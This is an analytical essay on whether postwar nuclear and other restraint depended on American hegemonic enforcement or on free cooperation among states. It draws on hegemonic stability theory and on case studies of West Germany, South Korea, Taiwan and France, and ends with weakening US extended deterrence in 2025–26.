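# Whether past restraint depended on American enforcement or on free cooperation

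## What separates enforced restraint from free cooperation

In international politics, restraint means that a state refrains from something dangerous or harmful that it could do. There are some large examples since 1945. *Durable institution under fire?*, an article on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), reports that more than thirty states have explored acquiring nuclear weapons and only nine have them today. The treaty binds all but five of its members not to acquire them. Nearly every country has stopped making the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The great powers have not fought each other directly on a large scale since the early 1950s.

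Throughout these decades the United States was the strongest state in the world or one of the two strongest, and it often used its strength to make others hold back. Some of the restraint may therefore be hegemonic enforcement, in which a hegemon (a state that has far more material power than others and uses it to set and uphold rules) produces restraint through threats, payments or protection. Some may be free cooperation, which states keep up for their own reasons or because others do, with no dominant state rewarding or punishing them. Most cases probably contain both, so the useful question is how much of the restraint would have survived without American pressure.

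People who believe that humanity can coordinate against shared dangers often cite past restraint as proof. It supports that belief if states held back freely, but if the United States made them hold back, it shows what one very strong state can do and is a poor guide to what states of equal power can manage together.

There are three competing conclusions. The first is that humanity needs a guardian, a power able to enforce restraint on everyone, such as a world government or, in some proposals, an AI system. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world" argument, that some future technology may be too destructive for a world of separate states to contain, tends to support this conclusion. The second is that limited hegemony is enough, with one leading state pressing some others on some matters, within limits set by its rivals, allies and voters. The third is that neither of these lessons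 applies to AI, because governments would have to restrain AI in a multipolar world, where several powers have comparable strength.

### Three kinds of restrained state

States may go without a weapon for different reasons, which are hard to tell apart from outside. A state may never have wanted the weapon. It may want the weapon only if its neighbours get it, and hold back as long as enough of them also hold back, which is conditional restraint. Or it may want the weapon regardless and hold back only because a stronger state threatens or pays it.

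In *After Hegemony* (1984), the political scientist Robert Keohane draws a related distinction between harmony and cooperation. Under harmony, the policies each government would have chosen anyway already suit the others. Cooperation starts from actual or potential conflict, and governments must adjust their policies to one another. Keohane counts adjustment under threat as cooperation, and argues that "hegemonic cooperation" is not a contradiction. "Free cooperation" is a narrower term than his because it excludes cooperation that a dominant state has extracted or bought.

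His illustrations show how hard it is to read motives from conduct. In the Prisoners' Dilemma, two partners in crime sit in separate rooms, and each can confess or stay silent. Each prisoner ranks the outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). A prisoner who confesses while the other stays silent gets 4 and leaves the other with 1. If both stay silent, each gets 3; if both confess, each gets 2. Confessing ranks higher whatever the other prisoner does (4 against 3, or 2 against 1), so two self-interested prisoners both confess and get 2 when they could have had 3. The dilemma describes an arms race if confessing stands for building the weapon.

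Keohane then supposes that the same players meet repeatedly and care about the future. In that case, staying silent can be in a player's interest, because confessing today invites punishment tomorrow. The political scientist Robert Axelrod showed that "tit for tat", in which a player cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, does well under these conditions. This conditional restraint needs no outside enforcer, but it does need players willing to retaliate.

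Now suppose the prisoners belong to the Mafia, which murders anyone who confesses. Silence earns 4 or 3, depending on what the other prisoner does, and confession earns 2 or 1. Silence has become the better choice in every case, though neither prisoner's character has changed. Finally, suppose one prisoner has a strong conscience and would rather suffer than betray a partner. Keohane gives this prisoner the same four numbers. The frightened prisoner and the principled one both stay silent, and an observer who sees only their silence could not tell them apart unless the Mafia went away.

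A signed treaty does not prove that cooperation was free. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes held that a promise made to a thief at gunpoint is still voluntary, and by that standard every treaty is voluntary. Keohane thinks this is misleading, and looks first at the constraints that powerful states impose before bargaining starts. During and just after the Second World War, the United States controlled the level of Britain's financial reserves and increased its own hold on Middle Eastern oil. This made Britain more dependent on American goodwill, and so made it harder for Britain to resist American plans for postwar trade and money. Britain accepted the plans, though even some of the British who agreed to the terms considered them a lamentable necessity. An ally that signs an arms treaty while American troops protect it may be in a similar position, even if nobody threatens it during the negotiations.

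### The case for a single enforcer

The main theory behind the enforcement reading, hegemonic stability theory, came from economics. In its crudest form, it holds that a dominant state is both necessary and sufficient for a stable international order. Cohen (2008), in *A Really Big Question*, traces it to the economist Charles Kindleberger, who worked on the Marshall Plan, the American programme of aid to postwar Europe, before he studied the history of the Great Depression.

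Kindleberger argued in 1973 that the slump of 1929 was so deep and long because Britain could no longer stabilise the world economy and the United States would not. A stabiliser had to keep its market open to other countries' goods, lend abroad over the long term when times were bad, and supply emergency cash in a crisis. He treated the resulting stability as a public good, meaning that nobody can shut others out of it and one country's use leaves no less for the rest. Each country therefore does best to free ride, enjoying the good while others provide it, but if every country does this, nobody provides it. A very large state can still have reason to provide the good because its own share of the benefit can exceed the whole cost.

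Kindleberger's hegemon is fairly benevolent. It carries more than its share of the burden and tolerates free riders. The political scientists Robert Gilpin and Stephen Krasner kept the structure of his argument but changed the hegemon's motive. In Gilpin's account, as Cohen summarises it, powerful states build an order to serve themselves, and it lasts until rising states find that they would gain more than they would lose by changing the rules. Such a hegemon can force markets open, or threaten to cut off trade and investment until others help to pay.

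Krasner's *State Power and the Structure of International Trade* (1976) made the argument testable. A large and advanced economy gains income from open trade but depends on it less than its partners do, so it can threaten closure at little cost to itself. A rising hegemon should therefore want open trade and be able to get it. It can offer access to its market, withhold grants, undersell a weaker state in other countries' markets or, where the gap in strength is very wide, use force. Krasner tested this against tariffs, the ratio of trade to national income, and the concentration of trade within regional blocs.

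The theory fitted three of Krasner's six periods (1820 to 1879, 1880 to 1900, and 1945 to 1960) but failed badly between the wars. The United States had the strongest economy after the First World War, yet it raised tariffs in 1922 and 1930. Krasner doubted that it was large enough to open the trading system even if it had tried, since its share of world trade was only 26 percent above Britain's, whereas Britain's share in the late nineteenth century had been about double that of its nearest rival. But he also found little sign that Washington tried, which suggests that a state with the power to enforce a rule will not necessarily do so.

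Enforcement had limits even in the theory's best cases. Britain at its height could not get the United States to lower its tariffs. After 1945 American officials used economic leverage to end Britain's system of imperial trade preferences, yet they tolerated the European Common Market and Japanese import restrictions to keep both regions as allies against the Soviet Union. Enforcement was therefore selective, and it was gentler with allies the hegemon could not risk losing.

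The growth of economic knowledge may also explain past restraint. *The 1930s and the 1980s* (Kindleberger, 1988) names it, alongside American leadership, as a possible reason why governments handled the aftermath of the Second World War better than that of the First. States that have learned from a disaster may avoid repeating it with or without a hegemon. Both the learning and American leadership were present after 1945, so their effects are hard to separate.

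All of this concerns trade and money. Stopping the spread of dangerous weapons is similar in one respect, because if one state does it, other countries are safer whether or not they helped. *Durable institution under fire?* applies the theory to the NPT and argues that leadership by Washington and Moscow was pivotal to the treaty's success. It also notes that the theory's best-known critics, including Keohane, did not examine nuclear weapons in detail. Their objections still need to be tested on nuclear weapons.

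### When no state will pay alone

The most direct objection concerns the number of enforcers. Suppose that enforcing a ban costs 10 a year and benefits everyone, whoever pays. Three states value the ban at 12, 4 and 3 a year. The first gains 2 by paying the whole bill, so it pays. The other two benefit without paying, and they have little reason to contribute because everyone knows the first state would lose by stopping.

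Now suppose power is spread more evenly, so the three states value the ban at 7, 6 and 3. The ban is worth 16 to the group and still costs 10. The first state would lose 3 by paying alone and the second would lose 4, so enforcement would end if it required a single payer. But the first two states together value the ban at 13. If each pays 5, the first gains 2 and the second gains 1. Both gain as long as the first pays more than 4 and less than 7 and the second pays the rest. No other pair would gain by sharing the cost, because the first and third would only break even and the second and third would lose 1.

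Bargaining over who pays what might stop the first two states from funding the ban. The first would like to pay little more than 4, and the second little more than 3. If both hold out for their best terms, they offer about 7 between them and the ban lapses. Each also has a reason to understate how much it values the ban. If the first claims to value it at 5 and the second at 4, the declared total is 9, and the ban looks like a waste of money even though it is worth 13 to them. The third state could make agreement easier by contributing, but it has a reason to free ride, since it gets its benefit of 3 for nothing if the other two agree without it. And if the states must pay before they see results, each of the first two may wait for the other to start.

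None of these obstacles makes free cooperation impossible. Each state has to contribute every year, so one that stops can expect its partner to stop as well, and with only two contributors, each can see what the other does. The economist Mancur Olson had already accepted that small groups might cooperate where large ones could not, and Thomas Schelling, another economist, described a core group whose members each contribute on condition that the others do.

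In *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, the political scientist Duncan Snidal (1985) extended this into a general criticism of the theory. He pointed out that it assumes both that the benefits at stake are public goods and that states cannot act collectively to provide them. Without the second assumption, hegemony is one special case of cooperation among several. His formal models included cases in which a hegemon's decline left the group better off and the benefits better distributed. One possible reason is that a state funding enforcement alone provides only as much as suits itself, while two states sharing the expense may provide more. In *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, Hovi and Rasch (1986) accepted Snidal's conclusion but thought his defence of it ill-founded, and offered a different model to support it.

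A small group of states can replace a hegemon, but it will not necessarily do so. *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony* studies the G7 group of rich democracies as a possible "group hegemon" and concludes that power and global interests are not enough, because the members also need an institution that makes their collaboration possible. The G7 includes the United States, so it is an awkward test of what states can do without American participation.

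### Whether institutions outlast the power that built them

Keohane accepted that American power had helped to create the postwar economic order, but replied that "international regimes are easier to maintain than to create". A regime is a set of rules and procedures around which governments' expectations settle. To found one, somebody has to take on the initial burden, overcome mistrust and settle the terms. Once it exists, governments can monitor each other's compliance, they have reputations to lose, and each new agreement can build on the old ones. The rules can therefore survive a hegemon's decline. As its power declines, other sizable states can increasingly provide the rewards and punishments that keep states in line.

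The argument also accounts for a pattern that hegemonic stability theory explains poorly. Keohane (1982), in *The Demand for International Regimes*, noted that rules often change years after power does, and that some institutions last much longer than others in the same field. The theory covers only who can supply rules and leaves out how much governments want them.

His main evidence came from the 1970s, when the American share of the world economy had fallen well below its postwar peak, and it differed between fields. In money, the United States ended the dollar's convertibility into gold in 1971 and the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates collapsed, but the International Monetary Fund survived and its members could still borrow from it. In trade, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade stayed in place, and countries that refused its rules could lose the tariff treatment that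 members gave one another. Krasner, writing in the middle of the decade, saw some drift towards protection but nothing decisive. In oil, exporting countries gained the advantage, and consuming countries responded by creating the International Energy Agency, whose members agreed to share supplies in an emergency.

The oil case shows that governments could still create a new institution, the International Energy Agency, after American power had peaked. It is weaker evidence of cooperation without a hegemon, because Keohane explains the agency partly by its expected benefit to alliances centred on the United States. Over the longer run, *Hegemonic Stability Theory* (Webb and Krasner 1989) found that trade had continued to grow faster than total output and that international finance had expanded dramatically, while oil prices and exchange rates had been unstable. This suggests that the rules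 for trade held up best.

The larger difficulty is that the United States was still the hegemon. Its share of world output fell from about a third in 1950 to under a quarter by 1975, but Cohen regards the 1950 figure as an aberration caused by wartime mobilisation at home and devastation elsewhere. By the end of the 1980s the decline had largely levelled off. The economist Susan Strange had insisted all along that the decline was a myth, and in 2000 Keohane conceded that she had been right and that a book truly about the world after hegemony would have to be about the distant future. The cooperation of the 1970s is therefore equally compatible with his theory and with the view that American power was still sustaining the system.

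A hegemon that withdraws its support while it is still strong, as the United States did between the wars, may provide a sharper test. BasisPoint Insight's *Prepare For The Global Euro* (2025) draws on Kindleberger for this reason, to explain the upheaval from President Donald Trump's tariff war. Dominance can also fade in one field and persist in another. *Oil and Order* (2021) describes an American shift from hegemony to "partial hegemony" over oil during the twentieth century, with similar shifts now under way elsewhere. American power over nuclear exports, chemical markets and military alliances therefore needs to be measured separately.

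Keohane's reasoning may also apply less well to weapons than to tariffs. He notes that governments can usually reverse a decision to cooperate once they find their partners cheating, which lowers the temptation to cheat. A government can match a new tariff within months, but a state that has kept its word may be years behind a neighbour that has secretly finished a bomb, and the neighbour is dangerous in the meantime. This makes conditional restraint harder to maintain without good inspection, which somebody also has to pay for.

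### Four tests for each case

Four questions can separate the three kinds of state, at least roughly. The table gives the answers to expect from each.

| Test | Did not want it | Held back while others did | Held back under threat or for payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the target want the thing? | No | Yes, if others got it | Yes |
| Did the United States threaten or pay? | Perhaps, with little effect | Perhaps, but others' conduct mattered more | Yes |
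| Did restraint follow the pressure? | No, it came first | It followed the restraint of others | Yes |
| Did it last when the pressure eased or someone else took over? | Yes | As long as enough others held back | Only if another enforcer took over |

Secret programmes, budgets, and what leaders told each other in private are evidence of what a state wanted. Public statements are weaker evidence, because a government that has given way under pressure has good reason to present the result as its own choice. American protection can also change what a state wants. A state that feels safe under it may sincerely lose interest in nuclear weapons, and its lack of interest is then partly a result of that protection.

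A search for threats and payments has to include standing arrangements such as troops, loans and fuel supplies, as Britain's position in 1945 shows. The search is also subject to a selection effect, because a government that expects punishment may never start a programme. The confrontations an observer can see are then mostly with states that fear alone did not stop, so counting them will understate how well threats work.

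Timing is limited evidence that American enforcement caused a state's restraint. Keohane warns against concluding that one thing caused another merely because it came first. A government may drop a programme after an American threat because the programme was failing, or because a rival had dropped its own. The case that the threat caused the decision is stronger when the threat was specific, the state complied soon afterwards, and its leaders discussed the threat when they decided.

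The last test comes closest to removing the enforcer, the Mafia in the prisoners' story. It is also the hardest to run, because American pressure has rarely disappeared altogether, and where it eased, a neighbour, an international agency or another great power may have stepped in. Restraint that continued because another state took over the threats was still enforced, so it counts against free cooperation even though Washington wasn't involved.

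## Why West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan did not build the bomb

West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan all took steps towards nuclear weapons during the Cold War, then stopped. Each relied on the United States for its defence, which included a promise to defend it with American nuclear weapons. This kind of promise is called extended deterrence, often known as the nuclear umbrella. If American enforcement explains restraint anywhere, it should here, because these governments wanted at least the option of a bomb and the United States told them to give it up.

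Protection alone did not stop allies from wanting the bomb. Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, studied West Germany and concluded that a patron may also have to threaten to abandon its client. Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, reports that Gerzhoy counted twelve American clients out of twenty-seven that explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Five of them (South Korea, Taiwan, France, Britain and West Germany) hosted large contingents of American troops and American nuclear weapons. Lanoszka (2018), in *Atomic Assurance*, counts about thirty states that have at least considered the bomb since 1945, more than half of them aligned with the United States. By the 1970s, five of NATO's fourteen allies had considered it, compared with one of the seven members of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact.

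These counts do not prove that American protection failed, because the United States tended to protect rich, technically advanced states with dangerous neighbours, which had more reason and ability than most to build a bomb. Fifteen of the twenty-seven American clients Gerzhoy counts never explored building one. Some of those fifteen may have felt safe enough because of American protection, but the other twelve need a further explanation.

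### How protection becomes leverage

A state that faces a nuclear-armed enemy wants a way to deter it. If a powerful ally promises to do that, a bomb of the state's own adds less safety and may not be worth the money and trouble. The promise reduces the state's desire for a bomb only to the extent that the state believes it.

That belief is hard to create. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957 and showed that its rockets could reach America, Europeans asked whether Washington would risk Boston to save Berlin. Denis Healey, Britain's defence minister for most of the 1960s, reckoned that a 5 percent chance of American retaliation was enough to deter an aggressor, but allies needed 95 percent to feel reassured. Ivo Daalder recalls the remark in an October 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article, which the Russian site InoSMI translated.

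According to van Hooft (2026), in *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes*, the United States tried to close this gap by stationing thousands of troops on allied territory, so that any large attack would involve Americans from the start. It also kept strong conventional forces and smaller nuclear weapons, which gave a president options other than surrender or all-out nuclear war. Finally, it tried to limit the damage a nuclear attack could do to America itself, through missile defences and plans to destroy enemy weapons before launch. Moscow and later Beijing feared that these last measures would leave them unable to strike back, so the policy that restrained allies also gave them a reason to arm.

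Lanoszka thinks troops matter most. Written guarantees are often vague, and no world government can force a patron to honour them. Allies therefore look for something they can see, and he finds that they care more about conventional forces on their soil than about the smaller nuclear weapons that may accompany them. When they expect a large, unilateral American withdrawal, they start to doubt the whole guarantee.

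Relying on another country's army also creates dependence. The protected state builds forces to fight alongside its patron's, rather than the forces it would need to fight alone. Building those would take years, and the patron can withdraw the troops that reassure the protected state.

In Gerzhoy's account, clients in dangerous places always have some interest in the bomb, because they can never be sure that their patron's commitment will last. To stop a client, the patron has to threaten to withdraw its protection if the client continues its weapons program and promise to maintain it if the client stops. This works better the more the client depends on the patron militarily.

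Lanoszka sees a contradiction in the idea that a threat of abandonment can stop a state from seeking the bomb if fear of abandonment is what makes the state want it. An invented example shows when such a threat could work. Suppose an ally puts its chance of avoiding attack over the next ten years at 90 percent with American protection alone, 95 percent with both protection and its own bomb, and 60 percent with neither. If it loses protection and starts building, the chance is 70 percent, because the bomb will be ready only late in the decade.

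If Washington makes no threat, the bomb raises the ally's chance from 90 to 95 percent, and the ally may decide to build it. If Washington would certainly leave in response, building lowers the chance from 90 to 70 percent, so the ally should stop. This assumes that Washington will stay if the ally complies. If the ally thinks there is only an even chance of that, complying gives it 75 percent, the average of 90 and 60, which is still above 70. At a one-in-three chance, complying also gives 70 percent, and below that the ally does better to build the bomb despite the threat. Gerzhoy's answer to the contradiction therefore depends on the ally believing Washington's promise to stay.

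Korda (2018) reaches a similar conclusion from the historical record, finding that guarantees alone or threats alone are likely to encourage an ally to hedge by developing the ability to build a bomb without deciding to build one. Using both at once is difficult. Blankenship (2018), in *Promises under Pressure*, argues that every reassurance reduces the patron's bargaining power, because repeated promises to stay make a threat to leave less convincing. The patron's threats are more effective when its own voters want to bring the troops home and when the ally faces serious danger, but pressure from those voters also makes a promise to stay harder for the ally to trust.

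Washington and its allies each had leverage over the other. Blankenship finds that allies receive more reassurance when they have other options, including the ability to build nuclear weapons. The allies therefore obtained some of Washington's protection by being capable of building a bomb.

### West Germany from 1954 to 1969

In October 1954 Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, promised not to manufacture atomic, biological or chemical weapons on West German territory. The promise helped his country regain its sovereignty and join NATO the following year. But it did not bar West Germany from obtaining weapons made by others or taking part in a project abroad.

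Adenauer's government soon explored those gaps. Van Hooft explains that West Germany could not accept complete dependence on the United States, especially because any escalation would have destroyed German territory. In 1956 newspapers reported that the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted deep cuts in American forces, and Adenauer began to press for access to nuclear weapons. In 1957 and 1958 the defence ministers of France, Italy and West Germany agreed to work on them together. Charles de Gaulle ended the nuclear part of the project when he returned to power in 1958.

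The United States had no settled policy against an allied bomb at this stage. President Dwight Eisenhower thought letting selected allies have nuclear weapons would be fair and would allow him to bring American troops home. His government gave West German troops physical access to American nuclear weapons under a NATO stockpile plan. It also proposed the Multilateral Force, which became a plan for a fleet of ships carrying about 200 missiles. European allies would help run and pay for the fleet, but the American president would keep the final say over a launch.

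American pressure grew under President John F. Kennedy. In January 1963 Adenauer signed a friendship treaty with de Gaulle, who wanted a Europe less dependent on Washington. The Kennedy administration opposed this partnership by threatening to abandon West Germany. The West German parliament ratified the treaty only after adding a preamble that reaffirmed the country's ties to the United States and NATO, and Adenauer left office that autumn.

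American promises mattered as much as American threats. When President Lyndon Johnson abandoned the Multilateral Force in the mid-1960s, he undermined American assurances, and West Germany again showed interest in nuclear weapons. NATO then set up the Nuclear Planning Group, which let European governments take part in American nuclear planning. Daalder describes this as a bargain in which the Europeans agreed to give up their own bombs in return for influence over American strategy. West Germany signed the NPT in November 1969, soon after Willy Brandt became chancellor, and ratified it in 1975.

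Gerzhoy concludes that West Germany gave up its nuclear ambitions only because of American coercion and assurances. Miller finds the evidence convincing, but he was a sympathetic reviewer, since he has argued in his own research that American pressure has prevented proliferation. He notes that a rival theory, by Nuno Monteiro and Alexandre Debs, cannot explain why Bonn wanted the bomb at all. Under that theory, an ally will see little benefit in a bomb if its patron shares its enemies and can deal with them. The United States shared West Germany's only serious enemy, the Soviet Union, and had hundreds of thousands of troops in the country, yet Bonn remained interested in the bomb.

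Miller also raises two problems with Gerzhoy's argument. First, Gerzhoy does not make clear what counts as enough reassurance. He initially suggests troops and military consultation, but the trouble over the Multilateral Force implies that a share in controlling nuclear weapons mattered too. Second, if American threats were so effective, it is unclear why Bonn did not foresee them and decide against seeking the bomb. Miller suggests that Washington had no reputation for enforcing nonproliferation until the 1970s, so the West Germans may not have expected such harsh treatment.

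Lanoszka gives the United States less credit, pointing to its severe difficulty in curbing West German behaviour. West Germany also kept the ability to enrich uranium and reprocess used reactor fuel. Both processes can serve a civilian industry and produce material for bombs. American pressure may have decided whether West Germany signed the treaty, but it did not remove the technical option of building a bomb.

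The West German case fits the enforcement explanation fairly well on motive, pressure and timing. The government wanted access to nuclear weapons, the United States made threats, and the ambition faded afterward. But the strongest pressure came about six years before West Germany signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, and by then a new government had its own reason to sign because it wanted better relations with the Soviet bloc.

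### South Korea in the 1970s

In 1971 President Richard Nixon removed one of the two American divisions in South Korea, about 20,000 soldiers, under a policy of leaving Asian allies to do more of their own fighting. President Park Chung-hee had not agreed to the withdrawal and could not be sure that the remaining troops would stay. He then started secret work on nuclear weapons in the early 1970s, and his government negotiated with France to buy a reprocessing plant that could have separated plutonium.

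India's nuclear test in May 1974 made Washington more alert to such purchases. Lanoszka dates the American campaign against the South Korean programme to 1974–76. The Ford administration pressed Seoul to ratify the NPT, which it did in 1975. American officials also warned that the French plant would endanger loans for a civilian power reactor and the wider relationship between the two countries, including security ties. South Korea cancelled the plant in January 1976.

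Jimmy Carter then put that success at risk. He had campaigned on withdrawing all American ground troops from South Korea, and after he took office in 1977 the fear of proliferation returned. Lanoszka describes a meeting in mid-1977 between the American ambassador in Seoul and South Korean officials and scientists. A nuclear scientist proposed that the United States extend to South Korea the nuclear umbrella it gave Japan. The ambassador was baffled, because South Korea already had a defence treaty and American nuclear weapons on its soil. The planned withdrawal had apparently made the South Koreans doubt the rest of the guarantee.

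Carter eventually dropped the planned troop cuts. In a SpaceWar report, the analyst Kacprzyk cites this decision as an example of how Washington has combined pressure with added reassurance to deal with proliferation by allies. Park's intelligence chief shot him dead in October 1979. General Chun Doo-hwan, who took power in a coup that December and became president in 1980, wanted American recognition and wound down the weapons work. Even so, according to Lanoszka, South Korea kept violating nuclear safeguards (the accounting and inspection rules meant to keep civilian material out of weapons) into the early 1980s.

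South Korea's case supports enforcement, because the government wanted the bomb and gave up its French plant after specific threats. It also supports Lanoszka's view that deterring interest in the bomb is easier than eliminating it later. He adds that South Korea was an easy target because its programme was at an early stage, and that Washington wanted to show its commitment to nonproliferation at the time. Washington was also partly repairing damage it had done itself, since Nixon's troop withdrawal preceded the programme and Carter's withdrawal plan revived the fear of abandonment.

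### Taiwan and the shutdown of 1988

Taiwan began its nuclear effort after China tested a bomb in October 1964. The governments in Taipei and Beijing each claimed to rule all of China, so the test gave Taiwan's main enemy a weapon that Taiwan could not match. Taiwan signed the NPT in 1968, but it also built a nuclear research institute with ties to the military and bought a research reactor from Canada. The reactor started up in 1973 and was the same general type as the one India used to make the plutonium for its nuclear test.

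The United States had protected Taiwan by treaty since the 1950s and had stationed troops and nuclear weapons there. It also supplied the enriched uranium for Taiwan's planned nuclear power stations. American officials used this dependence when evidence of reprocessing work emerged in the mid-1970s. They warned that such work would endanger nuclear cooperation, and in September 1976 Taiwan promised to give it up. In 1977 Washington made further demands, including that Taiwan close its reprocessing facilities and change how it operated the reactor.

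The military side of the relationship then weakened. In January 1979 the United States recognised the government in Beijing, and its defence treaty with Taiwan ended a year later. Congress replaced the treaty with the Taiwan Relations Act, which leaves unclear what the United States would do if China attacked. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Extended Deterrence and Regional Nuclear Capabilities* (2026) calls this arrangement "strategic ambiguity". If American protection alone explained Taiwan's restraint, this change should have made Taiwan want a bomb more.

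Research continued, and in 1987 Taiwan started to build a small facility for separating plutonium, contrary to its promise. The United States knew because Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of the nuclear institute, was informing the Central Intelligence Agency. He left for America in January 1988. Chiang Ching-kuo, Taiwan's president, died that month, and American officials pressed the new president, Lee Teng-hui, to close the research reactor. Taiwan shut it down within weeks and did not restart it.

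By 1988 Washington could no longer threaten to cancel a defence treaty, so that threat does not easily explain the shutdown. But Taiwan still needed American arms, nuclear fuel and export markets, and hoped the United States would intervene in a war. The case fits Lanoszka's emphasis on economic and technological reliance better than West Germany's does, although Taiwan's remaining military dependence prevents a clean comparison. The shutdown also depended on an informant. Without one, Washington might have learned of the facility too late, even with the same leverage.

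### France built one anyway

This leverage did not stop France, although France was a NATO member under American protection. Lanoszka lists it with Britain among the allies that feared abandonment and succeeded in acquiring the bomb. French work on a weapon advanced during the 1950s. In 1956 the United States forced France and Britain to stop their attack on Egypt during the Suez crisis, which persuaded many French leaders that American and French interests could diverge on important matters. France tested its first bomb in February 1960.

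Badalassi and Gloriant describe how France increasingly asserted its independence from 1959 until it withdrew from NATO's integrated command in March 1966. Meanwhile, West Germany strengthened its cooperation with the United States and Britain. They consider the full independence that the French believed they had recovered partly an illusion, while West Germany, divided and without its own deterrent, saw its existence as dependent on others.

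Geography helps to explain the difference. American forces in West Germany stood between the Soviet army and France, so the United States could hardly stop protecting France without abandoning West Germany. France could therefore defy Washington and keep most of the protection the troops provided. It also had the scientists and industry to finish building the bomb, and Lanoszka notes that, unlike Britain, it does not need American technological support to maintain its weapons. An ally that depends less on its patron for protection and technology is harder to coerce, as both Lanoszka and Gerzhoy would expect.

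But France is an imperfect example of failed coercion. Eisenhower was open to allied nuclear weapons, and the French programme matured before Washington had made nonproliferation a firm policy. If the United States had opposed the French programme as hard as it opposed South Korea's, France might not have built the bomb.

New Zealand is a minor contrasting case. The Congressional Research Service records that the United States suspended its defence commitments to New Zealand in the 1980s after the country changed its policies on nuclear weapons. New Zealand had begun to refuse visits by ships that might carry them, and it kept the ban. It had no dangerous neighbours, so losing American protection did it little harm.

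### Military threats against economic reliance

Lanoszka criticizes the view, which he attributes to Gerzhoy and Miller, that American coercion was decisive. Washington pressed South Korea and Taiwan quietly to avoid alarming China and Japan, so he doubts that other states learned much from it. Both states relapsed after the pressure. Restraint may also have been a by-product of other aims, since a South Korea without the bomb helped keep the peninsula stable while the United States improved its relations with China. The Ford administration did not press Japan as hard as it could have for clear nonproliferation pledges, which suggests that other interests sometimes came first.

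Lanoszka accepts that economic and technological pressure can work, and considers it the best tool a patron has once an ally has started a nuclear programme. Threatening to withhold loans or reactor fuel puts pressure on the ally without making it less safe, whereas threatening to remove more troops deepens the fear that started the programme. He expects a patron without economic or technological leverage to have trouble, and thinks an ally that does give up its programme may have reasons that have little to do with coercion.

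The evidence does not settle which kind of dependence mattered more, and the answer may differ between countries. Military dependence appears to have mattered more in West Germany, where the dispute was about troops and the control of nuclear weapons. The threats to South Korea covered both loans and security, so it is impossible to separate their effects. Taiwan after 1979 provides the best evidence that economic and technological reliance mattered.

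This disagreement matters less to the larger question than it seems to, because threatening to cut off reactor fuel is American enforcement just as much as threatening to withdraw troops. Lanoszka's more serious challenge is about how much restraint American pressure of any kind produced. If allies renounced the bomb partly because of cost, domestic politics or a change of leader, some of their restraint would have lasted without that pressure. But South Korea and Taiwan both kept working towards the bomb after promising not to seek it, which is evidence against a large role for free cooperation there.

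### Weaker protection in 2025 and 2026

Since 2025, American policy has created something close to a reverse test of why allies held back. If American protection made them want a bomb less, doubts about that protection should make them want one more. Allies that depend less on the United States should also become harder to stop, if dependence was what gave Washington leverage.

The Department of War's *2026 National Defense Strategy* (2026), issued in January, described a new approach in which allies in Europe and elsewhere would take the lead against threats less severe for Americans, "with critical but more limited support from the United States". They would no longer be "the dependencies of the last generation". According to Fortune (2026), the strategy described South Korea as capable of taking "primary responsibility" for deterring the North. If the policy succeeds, it will reduce the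 dependence that gave earlier presidents leverage over Bonn and Seoul.

It is somewhat unclear whether the nuclear promise still stands. Van Hooft writes that the strategy reaffirmed extended nuclear deterrence for Europe, but the Congressional Research Service finds no explicit mention of extended deterrence in it. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, made the promise explicit afterwards, telling NATO defence ministers in February that "we will continue to provide the U.S. extended nuclear deterrent" (Stars and Stripes, 2026). However, an official's speech is easier to revise than a published strategy.

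They also had to consider American conduct. Early in 2026 the Trump administration said it intended to acquire Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, a NATO ally, and it later threatened to leave NATO. In May it announced that it would withdraw about 5,000 troops from Germany and cancelled plans to send a combat team of 4,000 to 5,000 to Poland, according to Foreign Affairs' *The Coming Crisis of NATO Deterrence* (2026). The White House suggested that other forces might still go to Poland. Trump also ordered a reduction in joint exercises with South Korea, calling the exercises hostile to the North, according to a CNBC report (August 2026) reposted by the Argentine site Formosa Deportiva.

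European trust in American protection has fallen far. Daalder recounts a 2026 meeting where someone asked senior diplomats from several European countries whether they still believed the United States would defend them against an attack. Nobody raised a hand. One participant told him that without belief in NATO's mutual defence clause, extended deterrence was effectively dead.

Talk about nuclear weapons has increased as well. Truthout's *Growing Tensions With US Could Lead Europe Deeper Into Nuclear Proliferation* reported that Poland's prime minister said his country "would be safer if we had our own nuclear ...". Officials in some European capitals are privately discussing national bombs, according to Daalder. Van Hooft finds support for acquiring nuclear weapons among both elites and the public in South Korea and Japan. A YouGov poll of six European countries in January 2026 found a sharp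 rise in negative attitudes towards the United States over the past decade, but disliking a protector is only indirect evidence of wanting the bomb. Even direct support in a poll may disappear if the question mentions sanctions or the loss of an ally.

Some of the talk is about getting more protection from other countries. Sweden has said it might be willing to host American nuclear weapons in wartime, and the leaders of Finland and Lithuania have moved closer to ending their bans on stationing nuclear weapons at home. Japan's debate is partly about this too. Under its three non-nuclear principles, Japan will not possess nuclear weapons, produce them or let them in. Late in 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi was reluctant to rule out revising the principles. If Japan relaxed only the third, it could admit American weapons without having any of its own. In August 2026, on the anniversary of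 the bombing of Hiroshima, Takaichi emphasised Japan's commitment to the principles, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News 8/6/26* (2026).

South Korea has come closer to hedging. In the summer of 2026, CNBC reported, the United States opened talks with it on peaceful enrichment and reprocessing. Agreements with Washington had kept South Korea from reprocessing since the 1970s, so allowing it would relax one of the most lasting results of earlier American pressure. A state that can make its own fissile material needs less time to build a weapon if it later decides to, though enrichment has ordinary civilian uses and the talks do not show that Seoul intends to build one.

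Van Hooft expects more of this, with several allies making technical preparations but few rushing to build a bomb, because that would be hard to do undetected. Many are buying long-range precision missiles, which may reduce their desire for nuclear weapons but would also give them much of what they need to deliver such weapons.

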